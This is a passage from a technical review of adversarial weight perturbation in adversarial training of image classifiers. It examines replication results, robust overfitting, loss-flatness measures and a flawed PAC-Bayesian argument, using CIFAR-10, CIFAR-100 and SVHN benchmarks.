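| CIFAR-10 | per pixel | 10.29 | 8.35 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | per pixel | 9.46 | 6.40 | 3.49 | 0.43 |
| SVHN | $L_2$ | 2.70 | 1.84 | 5.70 | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 6.15 | 3.22 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
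| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ | 9.39 | 6.06 | 4.27 | 0.94 |

Under the per-pixel limit, early stopping alone would have supplied between two thirds and four fifths of AWP's gain at the last checkpoint. The gain at the best checkpoint is a fairer measure of what AWP adds, because early stopping requires no extra training. AWP does have a practical advantage on the two CIFAR data sets. Its last checkpoint there is always within a point of its best, so training can run to the end with little loss of robustness.

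The results differ on SVHN, where robustness under the $L_2$ limit falls 4.8 points from the best checkpoint to the last with AWP, but only 1.8 with plain AT. At its peak, the AWP network is 5.7 points above the best plain network, but its lead over that network shrinks to less than a point by the end of training. So AWP doesn't eliminate robust overfitting, and it still needs early stopping on this data set. This may be because SVHN networks peak so early. Under the per-pixel limit, plain AT came close to its highest robustness around epoch 10, leaving about 190 epochs to overfit. A larger weight perturbation might reduce the decline, but Wu and colleagues varied the perturbation size only on CIFAR-10.

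These results have held up well. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, reran all six comparisons as a baseline for their own modification of AWP. Each of their 24 figures for AT and AWP is within one point of the original. The odd SVHN result also recurred, with a larger drop with AWP (from 72.80% to 68.40%) than without it (from 66.71% to 65.25%). The close agreement is some evidence that the results are reliable, because researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to make the baseline look good.

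### Larger networks and AutoAttack

PGD-20 overstates robustness, so Wu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. They tested a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the usual width (WRN-34-10) on CIFAR-10, using the per-pixel limit and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each cell below gives the accuracy without AWP and then with it.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack |
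|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07% → 85.57% | 56.10% → 58.14% | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 56.33% → 59.27% | 53.08% → 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 58.56% → 60.68% | 51.10% → 54.23% | 3.13 |

The robust accuracies again come from the best checkpoint, so they already include the benefit of early stopping. Wu and colleagues picked that checkpoint separately for each attack, so the figures in one row may come from slightly different networks. TRADES with AWP ranked first among methods without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time.

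A defence can score well under PGD without being more robust if its gradients have become useless to the attacker. If AWP worked that way, attacks that don't need gradients would break it more easily than PGD does. Wu and colleagues tried one, SPSA, which estimates the direction of attack from the network's outputs alone. It was weaker than PGD against every network in the table, and AWP improved accuracy under it by 1.3 points for AT, 2.8 for TRADES and 3.9 for MART. These results, together with those from AutoAttack, which includes another gradient-free attack, make it unlikely that AWP's gains come from useless gradients.

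A separate benchmark gives a better idea of how much the gain varies. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *MAIR*, an open-source software package for adversarial training, list the same three methods on three networks. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, again without AWP and then with it:

| Network | AT | MART | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.67% → 50.80% | 47.51% → 50.03% | 49.45% → 51.62% |
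| WRN-28-10 | 52.05% → 54.30% | 51.29% → 54.46% | 52.81% → 55.85% |
| WRN-34-10 | 52.68% → 55.66% | 51.89% → 10.00% | 53.08% → 56.07% |

Eight of the nine gains lie between 2.1 and 3.2 points. For TRADES on WRN-34-10, the gain of 2.99 almost matches the original 3.09. For plain AT on the same network, Kim and colleagues report a gain of 2.98, twice the original 1.44. The two baselines are nearly identical (52.68% and 52.60%), so the difference comes from the runs with AWP. Those runs used nominally the same method but ended up 1.6 points apart, which is more than the whole original gain. A one-point advantage over AWP in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a newer method is better.

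The ninth result, 10.00%, is a failure. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a network would get this score by giving every image the same label. The benchmark lists the figure without comment, and training may have collapsed or the fault may lie elsewhere. The same combination can work, since Wu and colleagues reached 54.23% with it.

In this benchmark, moving from ResNet-18 to the far larger WRN-34-10 improves plain AT by 4.0 points. Adding AWP on ResNet-18 gains 2.1 points, about half as much, and takes roughly 8% more training time. The gain from AWP is no smaller on the wide networks, so it adds to the gain from using a larger network.

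All the networks above are convolutional, and the images in all three data sets are only 32 by 32 pixels. The gains may well differ on ImageNet photographs or in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### The effect on clean accuracy

Adversarial training already costs several points of accuracy on clean images, so a further loss would matter. AWP sometimes causes one and sometimes does the opposite. For the PreAct ResNet-18 in the original experiments, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint changed as follows:

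| Data set | Per-pixel limit | $L_2$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.18% → 93.85% | 93.69% → 95.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.57% → 82.00% | 89.57% → 90.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.33% → 54.19% | 62.65% → 65.07% |

The most worrying loss of clean accuracy is on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit, where AWP lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.6. At the last checkpoint, clean accuracy is still 3.5 points lower. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the network will face an attacker. Wu and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder than house numbers, and that the $L_2$ limit is an easier task in which robustness and clean accuracy conflict less. Both ideas fit the results in the table, but neither was tested separately.

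On the wide network, the loss of clean accuracy nearly disappears. In the original results, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points for AT and rose by 0.7 for TRADES and 0.3 for MART. Yu and colleagues found a fall of 0.9 points for AT and a rise of 0.1 for TRADES, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 between runs. A larger network may have enough capacity to resist the weight shift without losing accuracy on clean images. But if the main text of the AWP paper is right about its settings, the small network also trained with a shift twice as large, which could explain the difference between the networks just as well.

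### The gap before and after

A higher test score alone does not show how the robust generalization gap changed. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured robust accuracy on both training and test images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with seven-step PGD as the training attack, then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. The figures below are from the end of training, except in the early-stopping column.

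| Perturbation size $\gamma$ | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap (points) | Robust, test, with early stopping | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain AT) | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 | 45.4% | 79.8% |
| 0.001 | 81.7% | 41.3% | 40.4 | 45.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.005 | 68.2% | 45.0% | 23.2 | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 11.2 | 46.4% | 78.6% |

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the gap shrinks from 52.1 points to 11.2, which sounds like a near-solution to the problem. But a gap can close from either end:

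$$\underbrace{40.9}_{\text{gap closed}} = \underbrace{32.4}_{\text{lower training robustness}} + \underbrace{8.5}_{\text{higher test robustness}}$$

Nearly four fifths of the reduction in the gap between training and test robustness comes from the network doing worse on its training images. Only the remaining fifth comes from better robustness on test images, which is the improvement that matters for a robust classifier.

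Early stopping accounts for most of that fifth as well. Plain AT with early stopping reaches 45.4%, which recovers 8.2 of the 8.5 points that AWP gains by the end of training. When both methods use early stopping, AWP is ahead by 1.0 point with $\gamma = 0.01$ and by 1.3 with $\gamma = 0.005$. With only 1,000 test images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The gap closes by far too much for chance to explain. The other experiments use larger samples and suggest a real gain at the best checkpoint, closer to two or three points.

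Stutz and colleagues also tested networks released by other groups. The TRADES network, trained with early stopping, had a robust accuracy of 66.4% on training images and 53.6% on test images, a gap of 12.8 points. The network from Wu and colleagues, identifiable from its clean accuracy as TRADES with AWP, had 83.5% on training images and 56.1% on test images, a gap of 27.4 points. AWP more than doubled the gap here but still raised robust test accuracy by 2.5 points.

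The two comparisons give different results for the gap because they use different baselines. A plain network trained to the end has memorized most of its training set, and AWP reduces that memorization. Early stopping leaves a network undertrained, whereas AWP lets it keep learning without the usual loss of robustness on test images. In the second comparison, the AWP network scored 17 points higher on the training images and a modest 2.5 points higher on the test images. This result is closer to AWP's purpose, although the wider gap alone would suggest the opposite. The two released networks came from separate projects, so differences other than AWP may have contributed.

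### How large the weight shift should be

In the last table, each increase in perturbation size lowers training robustness more than it raises test robustness. Going from no shift to $\gamma = 0.001$ lowers training robustness by 7.6 points and raises test robustness by 4.1. Increasing $\gamma$ to 0.005 lowers training robustness by another 13.5 points and raises test robustness by 3.7. The final step to 0.01 lowers training robustness by 11.3 points and raises test robustness by only 0.7, and with early stopping test robustness falls slightly. Clean accuracy peaks at $\gamma = 0.001$ and then declines, so a very mild form of AWP improves both clean and robust accuracy at the end of training, although it still leaves a great deal of robust overfitting.

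Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on a PreAct ResNet-18. AT and TRADES both improved clearly for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, although each had its own best value in or near that range. The gap between training and test robust accuracy kept shrinking as $\gamma$ grew. It was smallest at 0.02, but robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images because the weight perturbation was so large that the network had trouble learning the task.

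Stutz and colleagues tried perturbation sizes from 0.0005 to 0.02 and chose 0.01, twice the value that Wu and colleagues mostly used. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the difference. A larger perturbation helps most at the end of training, when there is the most overfitting to prevent. With early stopping there is less overfitting, and 0.005 does at least as well as 0.01.

High training loss is further evidence that the usual setting may be too strong. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, trained the same PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked the adversarial loss. With AWP, the loss on the training images stayed high. They conclude from this and from curvature measurements that AWP may underfit. They propose a more selective penalty that would let the network fit its training data better, but leave its design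 to later work.

Yu and colleagues varied the perturbation size more widely, from an eighth of their standard value to eight times it. Small perturbations raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it significantly. They attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, since capacity used to resist weight perturbations can't be used to resist attacks on the image. They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and the last-checkpoint results support this. But in their own experiments AWP also raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.32% to 55.54%. Plain AT had hardly begun to overfit when it reached its best, so preventing the later decline can't be the whole explanation.

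## Does it help because the adversarial loss becomes flatter?

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributes the benefit of AWP to flatness. This explanation requires that AWP flattens the adversarial loss, that flat networks have a small robust generalization gap, and that flatness makes the gap small. At the usual perturbation sizes, AWP does flatten the loss, at least in random directions. Flat networks tend to be more robust on new images, but they don't reliably have a smaller gap, and the evidence that flatness reduces the gap is weak.

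### Plotting the loss

Nobody can draw a surface with millions of horizontal directions, so researchers plot slices of it. They choose a random direction $d$, move the weights along it by a distance $\alpha$, and plot the adversarial loss:

$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small groups of weights that each produce one output channel. Wu and colleagues scale the direction separately for each filter $j$ in each layer $l$:

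$$d_{l,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|$$

With this filter normalization, $\alpha = 0.1$ moves every filter by 10% of its own norm, so networks with large and small weights can be compared on one plot. Wu and colleagues drew ten random directions and got curves of similar shape.

The attack has to run again at every value of $\alpha$, because the worst alteration for one set of weights is usually not the worst for another. Two studies before AWP, by Prabhu and colleagues and by F. Yu and colleagues, found no link between flatness and robust generalization, but both attacked the images only once, at the original weights, and reused the results along the whole curve. The maximum in the formula can't be lower than the loss for any one alteration, so this shortcut gives the right loss at $\alpha = 0$ but usually underestimates it everywhere else, which makes the surface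 look flatter than it is.

The one-weight model from earlier, now with a weight of 0.1, shows the size of the error. The attacker can move the input anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and chooses 0.5, where the loss is 0.67. If the weight changes to −0.1, the worst input becomes 1.5, where the loss is 0.77, so the true rise is 0.10. Reusing the old input of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.72, a rise of 0.05, which is half the true rise.

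### Turning flatness into a number

Plots are hard to compare by eye. Stutz and colleagues found that a network trained with Adam, a common optimizer, looked less flat than plain AT in their plots, although it was more robust and, by their own average measure, less than half as sharp. They therefore defined two numerical measures of flatness, which in this report's notation are:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho(w+v)\big] - \rho(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_{v} \rho(w+v) - \rho(w)$$

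In both, $v$ can change each layer's weights by at most a fraction $\xi$ of their norm, $\|v_l\| \le \xi\|w_l\|$. A lower value means a flatter loss. Subtracting $\rho(w)$ keeps a network from counting as sharp merely because its loss is high.

Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness by drawing ten random weight shifts with $\xi = 0.5$, running PGD for 20 steps after each shift, and averaging the rise in loss over 1,000 test images. Worst-case flatness needs a much smaller $\xi$ because the loss climbs quickly in the worst direction. The paper gives 0.00075 in the experiment description and 0.003 in the appendix with the full results. The worst-case search adjusts the weights and images together for 20 iterations, restarts ten times, and keeps the worst result. AWP's own search is much weaker, taking one weight step on images that PGD has already attacked.

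### Changes that leave the predictions alone

The limit in both measures is relative to the weights because of the rescaling problem. Stutz and colleagues tested this on a trained ResNet-18 by multiplying the weights and biases of all its convolutional layers by 2 or by 0.5. The normalization layers that follow cancelled the change.

| Version of the same network | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
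|---|---|---|---|
| Weights halved | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Original | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weights doubled | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The eigenvalues match a simple calculation. If $L(2w) = L(w)$ for every $w$, differentiating twice gives $\nabla^2 L(2w) = \tfrac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L(w)$, and a quarter of 1990 is about 498. The relative measures hardly change, and random sampling accounts for the differences in the average-case column. Stutz and colleagues computed these eigenvalues on the clean loss and found that the largest one did not track robustness across training methods. According to *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), Hessian-based measures of the adversarial loss generally rely on fixed adversarial examples, so they have the same problem as the plots.

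Relative limits don't remove every ambiguity. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined the last layer of a classifier, whose weight matrix $W$ has one row per class. Adding the same vector to every row raises all the class scores by the same amount, and the predicted probabilities $p$ depend only on the differences between scores. The predictions therefore stay the same. But a flatness measure from recent work,

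$$B = \|W\|^2 \, \|h\|^2 \, \big(1 - \|p\|^2\big),$$

where $h$ is the input to the last layer, can grow without limit, because $\|W\|$ grows. Even a textbook convention, setting one class's row to zero, doubles $B$ on average compared with rows centred on zero.

The same argument applies to the limit $\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|$ in AWP and to both measures of Stutz and colleagues. If adding a common vector to every class's weights doubles the norm of the last layer, the allowed shift in that layer also doubles, and the network looks sharper even though its predictions are identical. The size of this effect in adversarially trained networks is unknown.

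### Whether AWP flattens the loss

Wu and colleagues used only plots to show that AWP flattens the adversarial loss. Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness at the end of training for several perturbation sizes.

| Perturbation size $\gamma$ | Robust accuracy, test | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain AT) | 37.2% | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| 0.001 | 41.3% | 1.44 | 13.82 |
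| 0.005 | 45.0% | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |

At 0.005 and 0.01, AWP clearly lowers the average-case flatness measure, where a lower value means a flatter surface. The worst-case result at 0.005 is less certain. When Stutz and colleagues retrained the plain network, its worst-case value was 5.1 instead of 6.49, so AWP's 4.46 may be little more than ordinary variation between runs.

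Flatness doesn't easily explain the result in the 0.001 row. This network is 4.1 points more robust than plain AT, but its loss is no flatter in random directions and twice as sharp in the worst directions. This is a single run, but the doubling in sharpness is far larger than the difference between the two plain networks. So a mild weight perturbation can improve robustness at the end of training without flattening the loss by either measure.

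Stutz and colleagues also plotted the loss along adversarial weight directions, the kind AWP trains against, and the AWP network looked very sharp in those plots. This may be partly because the plots extend to 2.5% of each layer's norm, while the network was trained with a limit of 1% and the worst-case measure stays within 0.3%. The loss can be fairly flat within the trained region and steep outside it, much as a network trained against small image changes may fail against larger ones. The plots also use a single batch of 128 test images, and the network was never trained against the weight shift that is worst for that batch.

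Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because AWP also does poorly on the worst-case measure compared with equally robust networks. With $\gamma = 0.01$ its value is 2.68. AutoAugment, which applies strong automatic transformations to the training images, reached nearly the same robust accuracy (46.0%) with a value of 0.69, and a cyclic learning rate reached 46.4% with 1.50. Neither method perturbs the weights. AWP's average-case value of 0.35 is in line with theirs (0.49 and 0.35), so its advantage in flatness is smallest in the worst-case directions it was designed for.

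### Whether flat networks have a smaller gap

Wu and colleagues first compared flatness with the gap between training and test robustness over one training run. The curves of their PreAct ResNet-18 stayed flat until its best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then steepened as the gap widened. They saw the same trend with two other architectures, two other data sets, the $L_2$ limit and two other learning-rate schedules.

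TRADES, MART, RST and early-stopped AT all had flatter curves and smaller gaps than plain AT trained to the end. Early-stopped AT had the flattest curve and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because training stopped before the network fit its training data well.

Stutz and colleagues measured the relationship in more than 70 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in training method, learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), activation function and other settings. The correlation between average-case flatness and the adversarial loss on test images was 0.85. For worst-case flatness it was 0.54, although that measure is closer to what AWP optimizes. For the average-case flatness of the clean loss it was only 0.27.

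These correlations are with the test loss, which can change without a matching change in robust accuracy or the gap. By the end of training, plain AT had an adversarial test loss of 3.91, well above the 2.3 that a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Much of that loss comes from confident wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward less extreme probabilities, cut the loss to 2.12 and the average-case flatness measure from 1.22 to 0.65, where lower means flatter, but robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Part of the 0.85 correlation may therefore reflect confidence, which affects both the loss and how steeply it rises as the weights change.

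Stutz and colleagues plotted the gap between test and training loss against average-case flatness. Flatter networks generally had smaller gaps, but the paper gives no coefficient. The released AWP and TRADES networks are an exception. The AWP network was flatter in both the average case (0.49 versus 0.61) and the worst case (0.09 versus 0.43), but it had the larger gap in robust accuracy.

Kim, Park and colleagues looked directly at the gap in a much larger study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, use of AWP, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The gaps under a ten-step PGD attack ranged from 0 to 70 points.

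They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks in pairs. It is 1 if the sharper network of each pair always has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller gap. Noise tolerance, in the table below, is based on how much random weight noise a network can take before its error rate rises by 10 points. The worst-case measures take one gradient step in the weights, and the average-case measure is the one from Stutz and colleagues. For every measure in the table, a higher value means a sharper network.

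| Flatness measure | Images | Gap, all networks | Gap, training loss at most 1.5 | Test robustness, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise tolerance | clean | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Noise tolerance | attacked | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Worst case, fixed radius | clean | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Worst case, fixed radius | attacked | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Worst case, relative to weights | clean | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.33 |
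| Worst case, relative to weights | attacked | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Average case | attacked | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |

If flat networks had smaller gaps, the correlations in both gap columns would be clearly positive. Only noise tolerance on attacked images fits this pattern, and Kim and colleagues attribute its high correlation to the difference between robust and non-robust networks. A network that misclassifies nearly every attacked image can't lose another 10 points of accuracy, so it counts as flat. It also has almost no gap, because it fails on both training and test images. Among networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, which excludes those that never became robust, the correlation drops to 0.26.

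In the average-case row, flatter networks were more robust on new images, as Stutz and colleagues also found, but they tended to have larger gaps. Non-robust networks probably explain much of this too, since leaving them out weakens the correlation from −0.36 to −0.15. The correlation never turned positive when Kim and colleagues held any single training setting fixed. For the fixed-radius measure on clean images, among networks with low training loss, flatter ones had clearly larger gaps without early stopping, but this relationship almost vanished with early stopping.

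One weakness of the study is that only the average-case measure repeats the attack after shifting the weights. The other rows for attacked images reuse fixed adversarial examples, the shortcut that Wu and colleagues blamed for earlier failures, so they are a poor test of the link Wu and colleagues reported between flatness and the gap. The average-case row is a fair test, and it does not support that link.

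Research on ordinary training has found similar problems. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed one optimizer's learning rate tenfold and reversed the trend of a widely used measure based on weight size, while test error behaved much as before. A correlation across differently trained networks may therefore reflect the training settings more than flatness.

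### Whether flatness is the cause

AWP provides some causal evidence that flatness helps, since it is designed to penalize sharpness and it improves test robustness. Stutz and colleagues found that Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, also made adversarial training more robust. But both methods also keep the network from fitting its training data closely. With $\gamma = 0.01$, AWP left the adversarial loss on training images at 0.99, compared with 0.17 for plain AT. AutoAugment left it at 1.08 and also produced a flat surface, although it isn't designed to do so. Reduced memorization could account for both the flatter loss and the smaller gap between training and test robustness, with neither causing the other.

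A fairer test compares networks that fit their training data equally well. In the results of Stutz and colleagues, five networks have a robust accuracy on training images between 66% and 69%:

| Training | Robust, training | Robust, test | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, $\gamma = 0.005$ | 68.2% | 45.0% | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| Added rotation-prediction task | 68.4% | 41.9% | 0.46 | 3.87 |
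| Strong weight decay | 67.2% | 41.9% | 0.51 | 3.94 |
| Batch size 8 | 68.6% | 41.8% | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| Entropy-SGD, three inner steps | 66.1% | 39.5% | 0.33 | 1.03 |

Flatness doesn't predict test robustness here. The flattest network is the least robust, and the network trained with small batches is as robust as the one trained with strong weight decay, despite being three times as sharp. The AWP network is the most robust, although three of the other four are flatter by either measure. The sample is small, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the Entropy-SGD network trained for only a third as many epochs. Still, AWP's lead over the others must come from something these measures don't capture.

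Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They grouped networks whose adversarial training loss differed by at most 0.1, and computed the correlation between each flatness measure and the gap within each group. The mean correlation was −0.12 for average-case flatness, and 0.05 and 0.01 for the two worst-case measures on attacked images. Across all networks, the training loss had a correlation of −0.78 with the gap, so networks that fit their attacked training images better tended to have larger gaps. Training loss predicts the gap far better than flatness does, and flatness adds almost nothing once the training loss is known.

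*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) proves that, in ordinary training, some of the flattest solutions of certain networks generalize poorly. If a flattening method finds one of the flattest solutions of such a network and it generalizes well, flatness alone can't be the reason. A direct experiment would have to change only flatness, which is hard. Han and colleagues used the last-layer measure $B$ as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalization. But Opazo showed that the penalty can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions, so its effect depends partly on how the weights represent those predictions.

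A flat loss may also be misleading if it is measured with a weak attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained with a one-step attack and without AWP. During the collapse, a running average of the weights stayed robust while the current weights did not. Pan interpolated linearly from the average to the current weights and repeated the one-step attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the path, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

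In this experiment, the one-step training loss was flat, but the full adversarial loss must have risen steeply as the network lost its robustness. Pan's result therefore doesn't contradict the case for a flat adversarial loss. However, a weight perturbation computed from a weak attack could entirely miss a direction in which the full loss rises steeply.

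## Do PAC-Bayesian bounds justify flattening the adversarial loss?

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* supports its experiments with a theoretical argument from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the expected test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The argument doesn't justify adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The bound applies to the average over random noise, while AWP uses a worst-case shift in the weights. For a network of realistic size, the bound is also in the thousands, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Later researchers derived useful training penalties from the same theory, but only through approximations under which the guarantee no longer holds.

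### The bound in words and symbols

Let $w$ be the trained weights and $u$ random noise, so that each draw of the noise gives a slightly different network $w+u$. In this argument, $\rho$ is the adversarial error on the $n$ training images, meaning the share of images on which an attack succeeds, and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ is the same error on new images. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training images,

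$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big] + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the noisy network's average error on new images. The right side adds its average error on the training images to a complexity term, the square root. $P$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that the analyst must choose before seeing the training data. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from that prior. It grows when the noise is narrow and when its centre is far from the prior, as *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) explains.

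The bound rests on the idea that noise limits how much a network can memorize. A network that works only at exact weight values may hold information about the training images in every decimal place. If it still works with noise added to its weights, a rough description of them is enough, which leaves less room for the peculiarities of individual images.

### The argument for AWP

Wu and colleagues take the bound from earlier work on ordinary training, replace the clean error with the adversarial error, and proceed in four steps.

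1. They add and subtract $\rho(w)$, which splits the noisy training error into the ordinary training error and a flatness term, $\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)$.
2. They choose Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ in every weight, and a Gaussian prior centred at zero. The complexity term then depends only on $\alpha$, $n$ and $\delta$, so it is the same for every network.
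3. They conclude that the flatness term controls the robust generalization gap.
4. They replace the average over the noise with a maximum, since an average can't exceed the maximum. AWP lowers that maximum, so it also lowers the bound.

The formulas contain two slips. The printed bound doesn't divide the logarithm by $n$, which would make the complexity term at least 15 for 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$. The next line of the paper includes the division, so this slip is harmless.

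The other slip matters more. For two Gaussians with the same variance whose centres are $\|w\|$ apart, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2\|w\|^2} = \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.005$, the correct divergence is 20,000 and the complexity term is 2.5, which is too large to limit an error rate. The paper prints the divergence as $1/(2\alpha)$, which gives 100 and a complexity term of 0.19, making the bound look like a meaningful limit.

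### Which steps can be repaired

Two of the gaps in the argument are easy to close. The first is that the prior has to be independent of the data, but its standard deviation $\alpha\|w\|$ depends on the learned weights. The usual remedy is to fix a grid of priors in advance, apply the bound to all of them and use the one whose standard deviation is closest to $\alpha\|w\|$. A grid of 1,000 priors adds only about 7 to the numerator under the square root. The second gap is that the bound counts errors, whereas AWP lowers the cross-entropy loss. But a network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least 0.69, and a low loss implies a low error.

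A harder problem is that nobody deploys the noisy network. Neyshabur and colleagues showed how to extend such bounds to the unperturbed weights, and *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses their method for its own bound. The method requires that, at least half the time, the noise changes every class score by less than a quarter of some chosen margin. It also counts a training image as an error unless the correct label leads by at least that margin. The argument for AWP skips the extension to unperturbed weights, so its conclusion applies only to networks with noisy weights.

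Replacing the average over the noise with a maximum is also a problem because Gaussian noise has no largest value. The maximum over all possible noise is the error of the worst weights anywhere, which is useless. AWP searches only within a small ball around the weights, and the inequality holds approximately if nearly all the noise falls inside that ball. This is easy to arrange in high dimensions, because the length of the noise is almost exactly $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for a network with $d$ weights. With 11.2 million weights, it differs from that value by more than a tenth of a percent only about once in several hundred thousand draws. Nearly all the noise therefore falls inside the ball if $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is slightly below AWP's limit $\gamma\|w\|$, but such short noise makes the complexity term enormous.

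Even if the argument were fully repaired, flatness would have a different role from the one in step 3. The complexity term alone limits the gap between the noisy network's test and training errors, and that term is constant in this setup. The flatness term appears only because the noisy network's test error is compared with the training error without noise. A flat network's training error stays low under noise, but the bound gives no reason to expect its test and training errors to be closer than a sharp network's when both include noise.

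### The numbers for a real network

A PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Let $r$ be the length of the noise divided by the length of the weight vector, so $r = \alpha\sqrt{d}$. Leaving out the logarithm, which hardly matters here, the complexity term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{d}{2nr^2}} = \frac{4}{r}\sqrt{\frac{11{,}200{,}000}{100{,}000}} \approx \frac{42}{r}$$

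| Length of the noise relative to the weights, $r$ | Noise per weight, $\alpha$ | Divergence | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (AWP's usual shift) | 0.0000015 | 224 billion | about 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.000003 | 56 billion | about 4,200 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 5.6 million | 42 |
| 17 | 0.005 | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| 42 | 0.0127 | 3,100 | 1.0 |

When the noise has the same length as AWP's shift, the PAC-Bayesian bound on the error is about 8,500, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is the same with a separate limit for each layer, as in AWP, if the prior also has a separate variance for each layer.

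Longer noise lowers the complexity term, but the noise must be 42 times as long as the weight vector to bring the term down to 1. Noise that long would erase everything the network has learned. The network would be guessing and would misclassify about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, so the whole bound would be about 1.9. With any shorter noise, the complexity term alone is above 1, so the bound is still above 1.

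The flatness term is also nearly the same with and without AWP when the random shifts are short, which is the only range where the ball argument works. Wu and colleagues found that random shifts visibly raise the adversarial loss of a plain AT network only when they are about as long as the weights. At half a percent of that length, the average rise is close to zero with or without AWP.

These figures remove the theoretical support for flatness, but they don't prove that it is irrelevant, since a bound can be far too large and still depend on the right quantity. The case for flatness therefore rests on the experiments. In these, AWP clearly affected flatness, but flatness was only weakly linked to the gap.

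### Bounds below 1

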